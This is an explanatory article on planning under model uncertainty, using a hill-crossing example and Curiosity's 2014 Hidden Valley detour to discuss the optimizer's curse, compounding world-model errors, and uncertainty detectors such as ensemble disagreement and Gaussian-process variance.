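# Planning under model uncertainty: when the shortest route runs through poorly understood parts of the world

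## A short route through ground the planner knows badly

Planning under model uncertainty means choosing a course of action using predictions that are more reliable in some places than in others. The problem arises in robotics, operations research and other fields where people compute a plan instead of trying out every option. The usual procedure is to fit a model to the available data, treat it as true, and choose the plan with the best predicted outcome. This works well as long as the plan stays within the conditions the data cover. Often the plan that looks best goes outside them, and someone then has to decide how much weight to give its predicted advantage.

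A vehicle has to cross a range of hills. The ridge road always takes 10 hours. The valley track takes 6 hours according to the model, but engineers fitted the model to drives on firm ground, and nobody has driven this valley floor. If the floor is soft, the trip takes 20 hours. The planner's best guess is that the floor has a 0.2 probability of being soft. The vehicle can also stop at the fork and spend 1 hour scouting, which reveals whether the floor is firm or soft before it commits to either road. The best option depends on the decision rule, because reasonable rules, such as minimizing the average time or minimizing the worst-case time, rank the three options differently.

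NASA's Curiosity rover was in a similar situation on Mars in August 2014. It had about three kilometres to go to the base of Mount Sharp, and sharp rocks had already torn holes in its wheels. Sand was expected to damage them more slowly. The *Curiosity Rover Report (Aug. 5, 2014)* from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, described a carefully selected path through a series of sand-filled canyons. The team's terrain map, available as The Planetary Society's *Curiosity terrain hazard map, Hidden Valley to Pahrump Hills*, has a separate colour for rippled sand, which is sometimes good for driving and sometimes makes the wheels slip.

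The rover drove into Hidden Valley, which is about as long as a football field, and slipped more than the team had expected from driving a test rover on sand dunes in California, according to JPL's *Curiosity Mars Rover Prepares for Fourth Rock Drilling* (2014). The team backed the rover out. JPL's *Mars Rover Team Chooses Not to Drill 'Bonanza King'* (2014) reports that, after further analysis of the sand, the project manager, Jim Erickson, judged that the valley did not appear navigable "with the desired degree of confidence", and the team chose a route to the north. The rover had completed the detour by 5 September, according to the Planetary Society's *Curiosity update, sols 727-747*. The case matches the example only loosely, because the team was weighing sand against wheel damage, not against hours, and neither JPL release gives a probability of bad sand. But the team had learned how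 wheels behave on sand in one place, and the attractive route crossed sand in another.

### From a model to a route

In this setting, a model is anything that takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next and the cost. It can be a map with driving times, a formula for wheel slip, or a neural network. In model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns a model from experience and plans with it, the term often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *World Models*. The planner is the person or program that uses the model to search for a good course of action, and cost is the quantity the planner tries to keep low, in this case hours.

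The planner produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The simplest kind is a fixed route. "Scout, then take the valley if the floor is firm and the ridge if it is soft" is also a policy, but it is not a route, because nobody can say beforehand which road the vehicle will use. When every outcome is predictable, a list of actions fixed at the start does as well as a rule that responds along the way, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. When outcomes are uncertain, the responsive rule can do better. In its most general form, a policy may depend on every state the vehicle has passed through and every action it has taken (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

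A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the costs. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The states therefore have to include any history that matters. After scouting, the vehicle is still at the fork, but "at the fork, floor firm" and "at the fork, floor soft" have to be separate states. Otherwise, a policy based only on the present state could not send the vehicle down different roads depending on what the scouting found.

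For a trip that ends on arrival, the best policy satisfies the shortest-path equation:

$$V(s) = \min_{a}\Big[\,c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the current state, and $V(s)$ is the lowest expected cost of getting from $s$ to the destination, where $V$ is zero. The sum is taken for each action $a$ available in $s$, and $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of that action. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the model's probability that the next state is $s'$, so the sum is the expected value of $V$ at the next state. The best first move minimises the immediate cost plus the expected remaining cost. Many texts, including Grand-Clément's, maximise reward instead of minimising cost. The equation is otherwise the same, apart from the sign and a discount on later rewards in his version.

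Planners find the shortest route by working backwards from the destination. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which one junction has a direct road to the goal costing 8 and a detour through two further junctions costing 2, 3 and 2. The detour totals 7, so the junction is given a value of 7, which is reused for every route through it without re-examining the roads beyond. This reuse makes the method efficient, but it also means that an error in one road's cost affects the value of every junction whose best route uses that road.

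In the nominal model, the single best-guess model used as if it were true, the valley floor is firm. The value at the fork is therefore the smaller of 10 and 6, and the vehicle goes through the valley.

The equation doesn't record where $P$ and $c$ came from, so it treats a travel time based on ten thousand drives the same as one based on a hunch. Because the planner picks the route with the lowest total, it tends to favour roads whose travel times the model underestimates. Gammelli and colleagues state that the method in its standard form requires "perfect knowledge" of the environment. They also name friction and contact as hard to model accurately, which is a problem when driving on sand. Their version allows for randomness but assumes the probabilities are known.

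Grand-Clément raises the same worry about a planner who estimates the transition probabilities by averaging past observations. A policy's value depends on those probabilities in a complicated way, since the probability of a trip of several steps is the product of the probabilities of its steps. He therefore writes that it is unclear whether a policy that does well under the estimate would do well under other probabilities, even close ones.

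### Chance, model uncertainty and misspecification

Even if the planner knew that the valley floor was firm, some crossings would take a few minutes longer than others because of a headwind or a fallen stone. This variation is chance, which remains even when the model is right, and the 6 hours in the example is an average over it. The floor is already either firm or soft, and the 0.2 describes the planner's ignorance of which. This ignorance is model uncertainty, doubt about how the world works that more data could reduce.

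Technical papers call chance "aleatoric" uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, a die, and model uncertainty "epistemic", from the Greek for knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives these derivations, then uses a coin toss to complicate the distinction. Most people treat the toss as pure chance, but somebody who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict it better than even odds, so part of the apparent chance was lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that the split depends on which class of models the analyst has chosen, because a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. Measuring something new has the same effect, as *JUCAL* (2026) observes of additional input features. A planner who starts recording soil moisture, for example, may find that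 rain caused half of the variation in crossing times that had seemed random. The distinction therefore depends on the model, but it is still useful because at any given moment the planner has a particular set of models and has to decide whether to gather data for it.

Whether more data helps also depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that a widely cited 2017 definition by Kendall and Gal, which describes epistemic uncertainty as what enough data can explain away, leaves this out. The paper divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more samples of the same sort and a part that goes away only with samples from somewhere else. The uncertainty about the valley is of the second kind. Another thousand drives on firm ground would make the 6-hour estimate more precise but leave the 0.2 unchanged, whereas one look at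 the valley floor would settle the question. Similarly, by Erickson's account, Curiosity's team didn't understand how the wheels interact with Martian sand ripples, and more driving in California alone probably wouldn't have taught them that.

A planner's models are misspecified when none of them is correct. Suppose the valley floor is a dry crust over mud, which holds a person on foot but breaks under a loaded vehicle. The planner considers only two models, "firm" and "soft", and neither describes this floor. The example assumes that scouting reveals the ground, but here it doesn't, because a scout on foot finds the surface hard and reports "firm". If a hundred scouts reported the same, the planner's probability of soft ground would fall towards zero, even though the danger to the vehicle would be unchanged.

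Data can sometimes expose a misspecified model. If someone fits a straight line to points from a curve, and the points cover enough of the curve, the errors follow a regular pattern that reveals the mistake. Over a short stretch, the line fits well, so the mistake is harder to see. Researchers disagree about what to call the resulting error. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, uses the example of a linear model fitted to quadratic data. Some call the error aleatoric because no amount of data removes it within the chosen class of models, while others call it epistemic because a better class would remove it. The paper attributes the dispute to having only two categories. A third category for this kind of error is more useful for planning, because neither waiting nor the usual sampling can be relied on to fix a list of models that lacks the true one.

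A planner that treats all of this as one quantity called "uncertainty" will make several kinds of mistake. The floor in the example stays the same from day to day, so if the vehicle makes the trip ten times, either all ten crossings are slow or none is. If softness instead varied independently each day, about two crossings in ten would be slow, and one day's crossing would not help predict the next. A planner that treats the 0.2 probability of soft ground as this kind of daily chance will spend 20 hours getting through the mud, then take the same route the next morning, still assuming 0.2. The reverse mistake is to spend time scouting the wind, which will have changed by the time the vehicle sets off. A planner using a single figure will also penalize a familiar but gusty road as heavily as an unknown one, although an hour's look helps only with the unknown one. And if it mistakes misspecification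 for ordinary model uncertainty, it will gather data, grow confident and drive onto the crust.

### What the answer depends on

The best of the three options for a given trip can depend on how good the estimate of uncertainty is, whether anyone can check the route before committing to it, whether the trip will be repeated, and whether a mistake can be undone.

The 0.2 might come from a count of two soft floors among ten comparable valleys, or somebody might have written it down because the software required a figure. Even the count would be weak evidence, because the standard exact 95 per cent confidence interval for two in ten runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. For 200 in 1,000, it runs from about 18 to 23 per cent. Grand-Clément suggests setting the margin of error around each transition probability according to how often that transition appears in the data, which would give the smaller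 sample a wider margin. These margins don't account for the possibility that the ten valleys were not comparable.

In the example, looking takes 1 hour and gives a definite answer. In practice, driving in is sometimes the only way to find out, and the place one most wants to learn about may be a poor place to do it. JPL quotes Erickson calling Hidden Valley "not a good location for experimenting"; its only navigable exits were at the north-eastern and south-western ends.

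A planner can use what it learns from a bad crossing only if it makes the trip again, so a first attempt is worth more when the trip will be repeated. Grand-Clément gives the example of a decision-maker who repeatedly faces the same fork. One branch always leads to a payment of 1 and the other always to nothing, but the decision-maker isn't told which is which. Among rules that ignore the past, tossing a coin every time has the best guarantee, an average of five payments over ten rounds. A rule that tosses once, then stays with that branch if it paid and switches if it didn't, averages nine and a half. (Grand-Clément discounts later payments; the plain count is simpler and supports the same conclusion.) Reinforcement learning has the same tension between trying something unfamiliar and using what has worked so far, known as exploration versus exploitation.

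All of this assumes that the vehicle survives the attempt. Curiosity was able to reverse out of Hidden Valley, and its team used what it had learned about the sand to choose the next route. In the example, too, the vehicle always arrives, after 20 hours at worst, and can set out again. If a vehicle gets permanently stuck, there is no arrival time to put in the table, and it cannot make the other nine trips.

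## Why the cheapest predicted route is often the one the model has wrong

The planner picked the valley because its 6-hour forecast was the lowest, and the lowest of several imperfect forecasts tends to be too low. Suppose that three routes across the hills all take 10 hours. The planner's forecast for each is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero over many forecasts. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 hour. If the forecasts one day are 9.2, 10.3 and 10.9 hours, the planner picks the first route, and the trip takes 10 hours. Over many days, the lowest forecast averages 9.15 hours, whichever route it belongs to, so the vehicle arrives an average of 0.85 hours later than the planner expected.

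This is the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) describe in *The Optimizer's Curse* for values to maximise rather than hours to minimise. The forecast for a route chosen in advance is right on average. But the planner chooses after seeing the forecasts and takes the lowest, which is more likely to be too low. More options make the underestimate larger. With 30 equally good options, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

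If one route really is faster than the others, the planner more often picks it on its merits, and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler simulated this with true values spaced evenly apart, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment look smaller than it is. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives new figures. Here are some of them, in hours, for forecasts with an error of 1 hour:

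| Gap between true times | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Probability of picking the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The 0.85 and the probabilities were already correct. For routes that truly take 10, 11 and 12 hours, the planner's chosen route still takes about half an hour longer than predicted, on average.

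The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is over-optimistic forecasts, not bad decisions. When all the errors are the same size and the planner knows nothing else about the routes, the route with the lowest forecast is still the best choice. In Gelman's version of the problem, a decision tree, the analyst picks the better option at each of many forks and then averages over the forks. The result is too high because the chosen option's value is overestimated at each fork. The shortest-path equation also takes a minimum at every junction, so if the estimates are noisy, the optimism builds up as the planner works back from the destination.

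### When some forecasts are worse than others

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by random amounts of up to 20 in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label both overestimates what they will get and makes the wrong choice, because they get 45 coins when they could have had 50.

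Ranking routes by predicted time favours the poorly modelled ones. Their forecasts vary more, so they are overrepresented among both the fastest and the slowest predictions, and the planner looks only at the fastest. The blogger titotal simulated the same problem for charities in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026). Speculative and well-studied projects were equally good on average, but the errors for the speculative ones were four times as large. According to a summary posted under the article, a speculative project ranked first 93 per cent of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring speculative projects nearly doubled the average number of lives saved.

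In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, Denrell and Liu (2012) argue that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. Whether they do depends on whether skill alone can produce an extreme result or luck is also needed. For the valley, we can similarly compare the probability that a route of this length really takes 6 hours with the probability that a forecast for untested ground is wrong by several hours.

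### Correcting the forecasts before choosing

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to make that comparison explicitly, using Bayes' rule. Before looking at the forecasts, the planner writes down how long routes of this kind usually take, as a prior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. If the prior and the forecast errors both follow bell curves, a forecast $x$ with error standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the corrected estimate

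$$\hat{x} = m + \alpha\,(x - m), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

The correction pulls each forecast towards the typical time, and pulls noisier forecasts further. If all the forecasts are equally noisy, each moves the same fraction of the way and their order doesn't change.

Suppose that routes of this distance take 12 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. The valley forecast is 6 hours with an error of 3, so $\alpha = 1/(1 + 9/4) = 0.31$ and the corrected estimate is 10.15 hours. The ridge forecast is 10 hours, now with an error of 0.5, so $\alpha = 0.94$ and the corrected estimate is 10.12 hours. The ridge road's expected time is shorter by about two minutes. This comparison uses only expected time and includes no risk aversion. Adding a penalty for the remaining uncertainty about the valley would be a further step.

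This prior describes how long comparable routes take and is separate from the guessed 0.2 probability that the valley floor is soft. Under that guess, the crossing takes either 6 or 20 hours, with an expected time of 8.8 hours, so the valley has the lower expected time. The two calculations are alternative ways to describe the doubt about the valley, and a planner who applied both would count some of it twice.

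One objection is that nobody can defend the prior's mean of 12 hours and standard deviation of 2. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* accepts the diagnosis but cannot see which prior to use. The summary of titotal's article lists the true spread of the options and the size and correlation of the errors as hard to estimate. The decision in the example depends on these numbers. The valley becomes the faster route if the prior mean is 11 hours, at 9.5 hours against 10.1 for the ridge, or if the mean stays at 12 and the standard deviation is 3, at 9.0 against 10.1.

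But using the raw forecasts implies a prior too. The formula leaves an imperfect forecast unchanged only if $\tau$ is infinite, which means that before seeing the forecast, the planner considered a thousand-hour crossing as plausible as a twelve-hour one. Anyone who knows the distance and the vehicle's usual speed can choose a better prior. With enough comparable routes, the planner can also estimate the prior from their records, as in hierarchical Bayesian models. This argument justifies some correction, but a two-minute margin is still no reason to prefer the ridge. The more robust result is that the valley's predicted four-hour lead shrinks to about an hour or less under all three priors.

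Other corrections do not start from a prior. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, derive estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid for an option chosen because it looked best. But Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that such corrections only fix the estimate of the chosen policy's value and do not help find a better policy. A planner with no defensible prior may need a different decision rule.

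### Errors that testing does not reveal

The correction also needs the size of the error, which was 3 hours for the valley. Engineers usually measure a model's error by holding back some of the data and comparing the model's forecasts with them. Here the held-back drives would all be on firm ground, so the measured error would be small and $\alpha$ for the valley would be close to 1.

The same problem affects published research on data-driven decisions, such as which patients should get a treatment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that reported the benefit of a policy learned from data. All but two used a model to estimate what would have happened under the new policy. Many gave no justification. Others justified it by saying that the model was accurate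 on held-out data, that the data came from random assignment, that the model family was rich enough to contain the truth, or that they chose the policy on one half of the data and evaluated it on the other.

Bastani and colleagues show that even all four together are not enough. Splitting the data works against random noise, because the noise that makes a policy look good in one half is absent from the other. It fails if both models are wrong in the same direction. This can happen when the models are too simple, or because of regularisation, a standard precaution against overfitting that pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce. For example, two valley models, each fitted to half of the firm-ground drives, would both predict 6 hours.

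To see how large the effect could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the usual method estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent. Published estimates for real refugee data range from 22 to 75 per cent. The real gains need not be zero. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the original research teams produced new estimates without a model, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these establish gains rigorously.

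### Errors that grow along the route

A model often forecasts a whole crossing as a chain of short forecasts. It predicts where the vehicle will be after one minute, then forecasts the next minute from that predicted position. If the first prediction is a metre too far left, the second forecast is for the wrong patch of sand. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on controlling small drones, attributes compounding error to this process, because each step starts from a state that all the earlier errors have shifted.

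Suppose that one step of the model adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, and that the real dynamics widen the gap between two nearby states by a factor of at most $L$ per step. If the prediction is off by $e_k$ after $k$ steps, then $e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \epsilon$. Starting from an exact position, this gives

$$e_K \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1}).$$

After ten steps, the error bound is $10\epsilon$ if $L = 1$, about $26\epsilon$ if $L = 1.2$, and less than $4.5\epsilon$ if $L = 0.8$. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) uses this bound and describes $L > 1$ as the norm for chaotic systems and for handling objects with a lot of contact. The bound is a worst case, and actual errors can grow more slowly. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested several learned models. The error of one, MoSim, grew exponentially although its short-term predictions were fairly accurate, while the error of three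 others grew much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest.

As an alternative, *Beyond Myopic World Models* proposes training a model to predict the end state in a single step, but concedes that the outcome of many steps can be harder to learn than the outcome of one. A review, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem. The error can therefore be much larger over a long stretch of poorly modelled ground than over a short one, which makes a misleadingly low forecast more likely.

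### What happens when the planner searches harder

A robot's planning program may compare thousands of candidate plans, and each one is another chance for a large error that makes a plan look better than it is. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in visual world models, neural networks that predict features of what a camera will see after a sequence of actions. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between the predicted outcome and an image of the goal. In the standard setting for one task, it draws 300 sequences, keeps the 10 with the smallest distance, and draws the next 300 around those. Over 30 rounds, it makes 9,000 evaluations.

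Jia and colleagues write the predicted cost $c(a)$ of a plan $a$ as its real cost $c_{\text{real}}(a)$ plus an error. If the planner takes the plan $\hat{a}$ with the lowest predicted cost out of $N$ candidates, its expected loss compared with the best candidate satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,c_{\text{real}}(\hat{a}) - \min_a c_{\text{real}}(a) \;\le\; 2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N},$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the errors and the logarithm is natural. The chosen plan looked at least as good as the truly best one, so it can be worse only by the difference between their two errors. The largest of $N$ errors in either direction averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, which accounts for the factor of 2. The bound is about $3\sigma$ for three candidates and $8.5\sigma$ for 9,000. It grows slowly with $N$ but in proportion to $\sigma$, so halving the errors lowers it as much as cutting 9,000 candidates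 to ten.

The bound assumes that the errors average zero, that very large ones are no more common than under a bell curve, and that the errors are unrelated to the real costs. An error that all the candidates share does no harm, because it leaves their order unchanged. The bound also assumes that the list of candidates is fixed without reference to the errors. These planners violate this last condition because they draw new candidates around those that had low predicted costs. Jia and colleagues therefore use the bound to make predictions and then test them. It is also doubtful that the errors average zero in the valley, since a model fitted to firm ground will underestimate the time on every kind of soft ground.

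The main test takes a failed task with a known solution and compares that solution's predicted cost with those of the plans the planner tried. If the known solution has the lowest predicted cost, the planner failed because it never found a good plan. Otherwise, the model scored a bad plan at least as well as a good one. In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the planner never found a good plan in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. In Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the planner failed on 67 of 112 tasks with the first model, and in all 67 the model scored a bad plan at least as well as the known solution. The model's predicted cost was 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real cost is zero, and 0.32 for the plans the planner chose.

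Making the search four times larger had the effects one would expect from this. With the first model, successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, predicted cost fell on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. With the second model, Metaworld successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. Jia and colleagues also retrieved 30 recorded demonstrations for each of 168 new Metaworld tasks. Letting a model choose among the 30 solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging them without the model solved 127.

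Metaworld and PushT differ in many ways besides the accuracy of the models, so the most informative experiment uses only PushT and changes only the model, making it worse by storing its numbers less precisely. Bad scores accounted for 22 per cent of the first model's failures at full precision, 80 per cent at 6 bits and all of them at 3 bits. The second model tolerated more rounding, but bad scores eventually accounted for all of its failures too. All of these results come from simulation, and the evidence for failures of search comes from PushT and one other simple two-dimensional task.

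Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tracked a single search by a planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The planner improves its plan by small adjustments that lower the predicted distance to the goal. They also ran the intermediate plans in the simulator to measure the real distance. It fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 adjustments, then stalled, and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7, because the later adjustments mostly exploited errors in the model. When the same model ranked eight finished plans from searches like this one, it picked the best 12 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It did better with eight recorded action sequences from the training data, which had not been optimised against it, picking the best 27 per cent of the time.

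Other experiments found less of this. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that adjust a plan step by step with planners that sample many plans, and all of them overestimated their results by nearly the same amount. The paper attributes this to how it trained its estimate of future reward. In *IMWM* (2026), replacing the learned model with the true dynamics barely improved the planner, whose remaining failures came from too little search. Together with the PushT results, these results mean that a failed plan is not by itself evidence of a bad model.

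*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that if the planner may choose among all policies, including those that change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or all policies tie in either the model's ranking or the real one. It also derives a planning horizon within which reversals beyond a chosen tolerance cannot occur. The general result guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but it does not identify the pair or show whether it includes the planner's chosen route.

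## Finding out where the model can be trusted

To correct the valley forecast, the planner needed to know that it was off by 3 hours, and no test on firm-ground drives could have shown that. Before setting out, the planner needs some sign that the valley forecast is less reliable than the ridge forecast. Ratner (2022), in *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models*, points out that a model is often inaccurate only in smaller regions of the robot's states and actions. If a program can find those regions, the planner can rely on the model everywhere else.

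Most detectors give each state and action a doubt score, which should be high where the model is wrong. Researchers often grade such a score by its AUC ("area under the curve"). Suppose a team has driven 20 routes, and the forecast was badly wrong for 5 and about right for 15. That makes 75 pairs of one bad forecast and one good one. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the bad forecast had the higher doubt score, with ties counting as half. If the bad forecast scored higher in 60 pairs and lower in the other 15, the AUC is 0.8. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a score that is always higher for the bad forecast gives an AUC of 1.

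The AUC takes into account the order of the scores but not their values, so the planner can't use it to decide how much uncertainty to accept. It also depends on what the researcher counts as a bad case. Some of the studies below count wrong predictions, while others count collisions or obstacles, and a score can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of models that someone trains separately on the same task. Where data are plentiful, training pushes all the models towards the same answer. Where data are missing, each model extrapolates in its own way, and the spread of the answers serves as the doubt score. For $K$ models with predictions $f_k(s,a)$ and average prediction $\bar f(s,a)$, the usual score is the variance:

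$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\rVert^2$$

The method needs several models but no examples of failure. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Liu, Peng and colleagues, adds five small networks to DreamerV3, which learns a world model and then learns to act from imagined runs inside it. The paper uses disagreement among these networks to estimate the "knowledge boundary" around the region where the world model's predictions are reliable. An imagined state counts as risky if the networks' disagreement about it is more than two standard deviations above the usual level for that many steps ahead. The program discards a run if at least a quarter of its states are risky. It also uses disagreement as a reason to explore.

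On a highway task in CARLA, a driving simulator, the average reward was 476, against 375 for plain DreamerV3. Crash intensity was worse, at 3,064 against 2,449, though the car also drove further, 502 metres against 391. Discarding risky runs helped even without the exploration, with an average score of 608 against 457 over six simulated control tasks. These figures measure the whole learning program, not how well disagreement ranks prediction errors. The threshold also depends on the "usual level" in the imagined runs themselves, so it rises if the model goes wrong in most of them at once.

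*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks a certainty score more directly, using CartPole, a simulated task with a pole balanced on a cart. The experimenters tested the learned models from the first five rounds of one training run. At each point on a grid of states, they applied the same 32 actions to the simulator and to each model. For every model, the region that the program treated as sufficiently certain lay inside the region where the average prediction error was below 0.01. CartPole has only a few state variables, so it is much easier to cover with data than a landscape.

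### Why the models can agree and be wrong

Suppose five models, all fitted to the firm-ground drives, forecast 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2 hours for the valley. Their standard deviation is about ten minutes. If the floor is soft, all five are wrong by about 14 hours. Their forecasts are still close together because the training data include no soft ground and the models have no input for softness. Disagreement measures only how much the forecast varies among the models that this training procedure tends to produce.

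More data of the same kind can make ensemble disagreement a less reliable sign of model error. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model inadequacy" for the kind of misspecification in which even the best version of a model is inaccurate because its structure is too simple. Given enough data, all the members of an ensemble can settle on that best version, so they stop disagreeing even though they are still wrong.

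One proposed remedy is to have a single model predict the spread of its own outcomes. A model that is too simple to explain the outcomes will treat them as noise, so its predicted spread should be wide where it is inadequate. Talvitie and colleagues built a test problem in which this fails. An agent walks down a hallway to a prize, and two indicator lights both come on if it wins. Nothing in the hallway is random, but the outcome depends on more history than the model keeps. The model gives each light an independent 1/3 chance of coming on, so it gives winning a probability of 1/9. When Talvitie and colleagues raised the number of lights to ten without changing anything else, the model's probability of winning fell to 1/59,049.

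The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which here drops from about 0.1 to 0.00002. By this measure the model's prediction has become almost certain, although the model still lacks the same history. An agent that used the predicted variance to decide when to rely on the model could still plan usefully with two lights, but with ten it did worse than an agent that used no model. Talvitie and colleagues propose tracking the lowest and highest outcomes the model allows, because these don't depend on the probabilities the model assigns to them.

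Shared errors can be a large part of the total. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examined two automated agents that triage cases, each wrong about 19 to 20 per cent of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4 per cent of cases, compared with the 3.8 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The agents agreed in 57 per cent of the cases the system got wrong.

Disagreement between models can still be informative when their errors overlap this much. *Wrong Together* (2026) used several language models to simulate people's answers to questions. The models shared 58 per cent of their error variance, yet their disagreement separated invalid from valid comparisons with an AUC of 0.87. For absolute levels, the AUC was 0.16 lower. A likely reason is that about two-thirds of the shared error was the same for every country, so it cancelled when countries were compared. Planners also compare routes,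 but softness affects the valley and not the ridge, so errors about softness don't cancel.

*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a shared blind spot in CARLA. The researchers trained a world model with five prediction heads on 96,000 frames of expert driving, and used the disagreement among the heads as the doubt score. They then took 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, and had the model predict the next 15 steps without new images. A separate detector, reading the model's internal state, told the two kinds of sequence apart with an AUC of 0.85 at the start and 0.71 after 15 steps, apparently because the state held less information about the obstacle as the model predicted further ahead. Disagreement had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, which is chance level, because the heads all lost the obstacle in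 the same way and their predictions still agreed. When the program did not have the obstacles' coordinates, the car avoided none of them.

The study covers one trained model and three routes. Kwon and colleagues trained the detector only on observed states, so part of the fall to 0.71 may come from applying it to imagined ones. The AUC of 0.52 measures how well disagreement identifies obstacles, not prediction errors in general, but it does show that disagreement gave the planner no warning of the error that mattered most for driving.

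In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared disagreement with prediction error. Disagreement ranked the errors usefully only near the training data, and the ranking got worse further away. If this holds for other models, disagreement is least reliable in the unfamiliar regions where a planner most needs it. Vakalis limits the finding to the models and tasks tested.

### Distance from the data

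A detector can also ignore the predictions and look only at how far a new case is from the training data. Gaussian-process variance works much like this. A Gaussian process is a statistical model built on a kernel $k(x,x')$, which says how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are related and usually falls with the distance between them. If someone has measured outcomes at inputs $X$, the variance of the prediction at a new input $x$ is

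$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,[K + \sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

Here $k(x,x)$ is the variance before any data, $K$ contains the kernel values between the measured inputs, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The second term is the variance that the data remove. The measured outcomes do not appear in the formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken and not on how surprising the results were.

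The variance therefore depends heavily on the kernel. Suppose that the only input is soil moisture, the one past drive was at 10 per cent, and the valley floor is at 30 per cent. Before any data, the standard deviation of the crossing time is 4 hours. With a common bell-shaped kernel and no noise, the variance at a moisture difference $d$ from the past drive is $16\,(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2})$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the relation fades. If $\ell$ is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation for the valley is still almost 4 hours. If $\ell$ is 100, it is 0.8 hours. Programs usually fit $\ell$ to the data, but drives at nearly the same moisture provide little information about it. And if the model has no moisture input at all, the valley can have the same inputs as a familiar road of the same length and slope, and the variance will be close to zero.

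The exact calculation also becomes slow with large datasets, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. For neural world models, researchers often use measures of distance that are faster to compute. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) fits an ellipsoid around the model's internal representations of known data and requires planned states to stay inside it. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) uses a novelty detector for the same purpose.

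None of these needs examples of failure, but each needs a representation in which places that behave differently are far apart. A camera may give nearly identical images of firm ground and of a dry crust over mud. Distance can also cause false alarms, since a vehicle may handle the same rock just as well a hundred kilometres away. Combining distance with disagreement may not help either. Vakalis settled on a score that added closeness to the training data to ensemble disagreement before testing it on held-out families of cases. The score ranked errors worse than before in both transfers, while ensemble disagreement alone remained informative.

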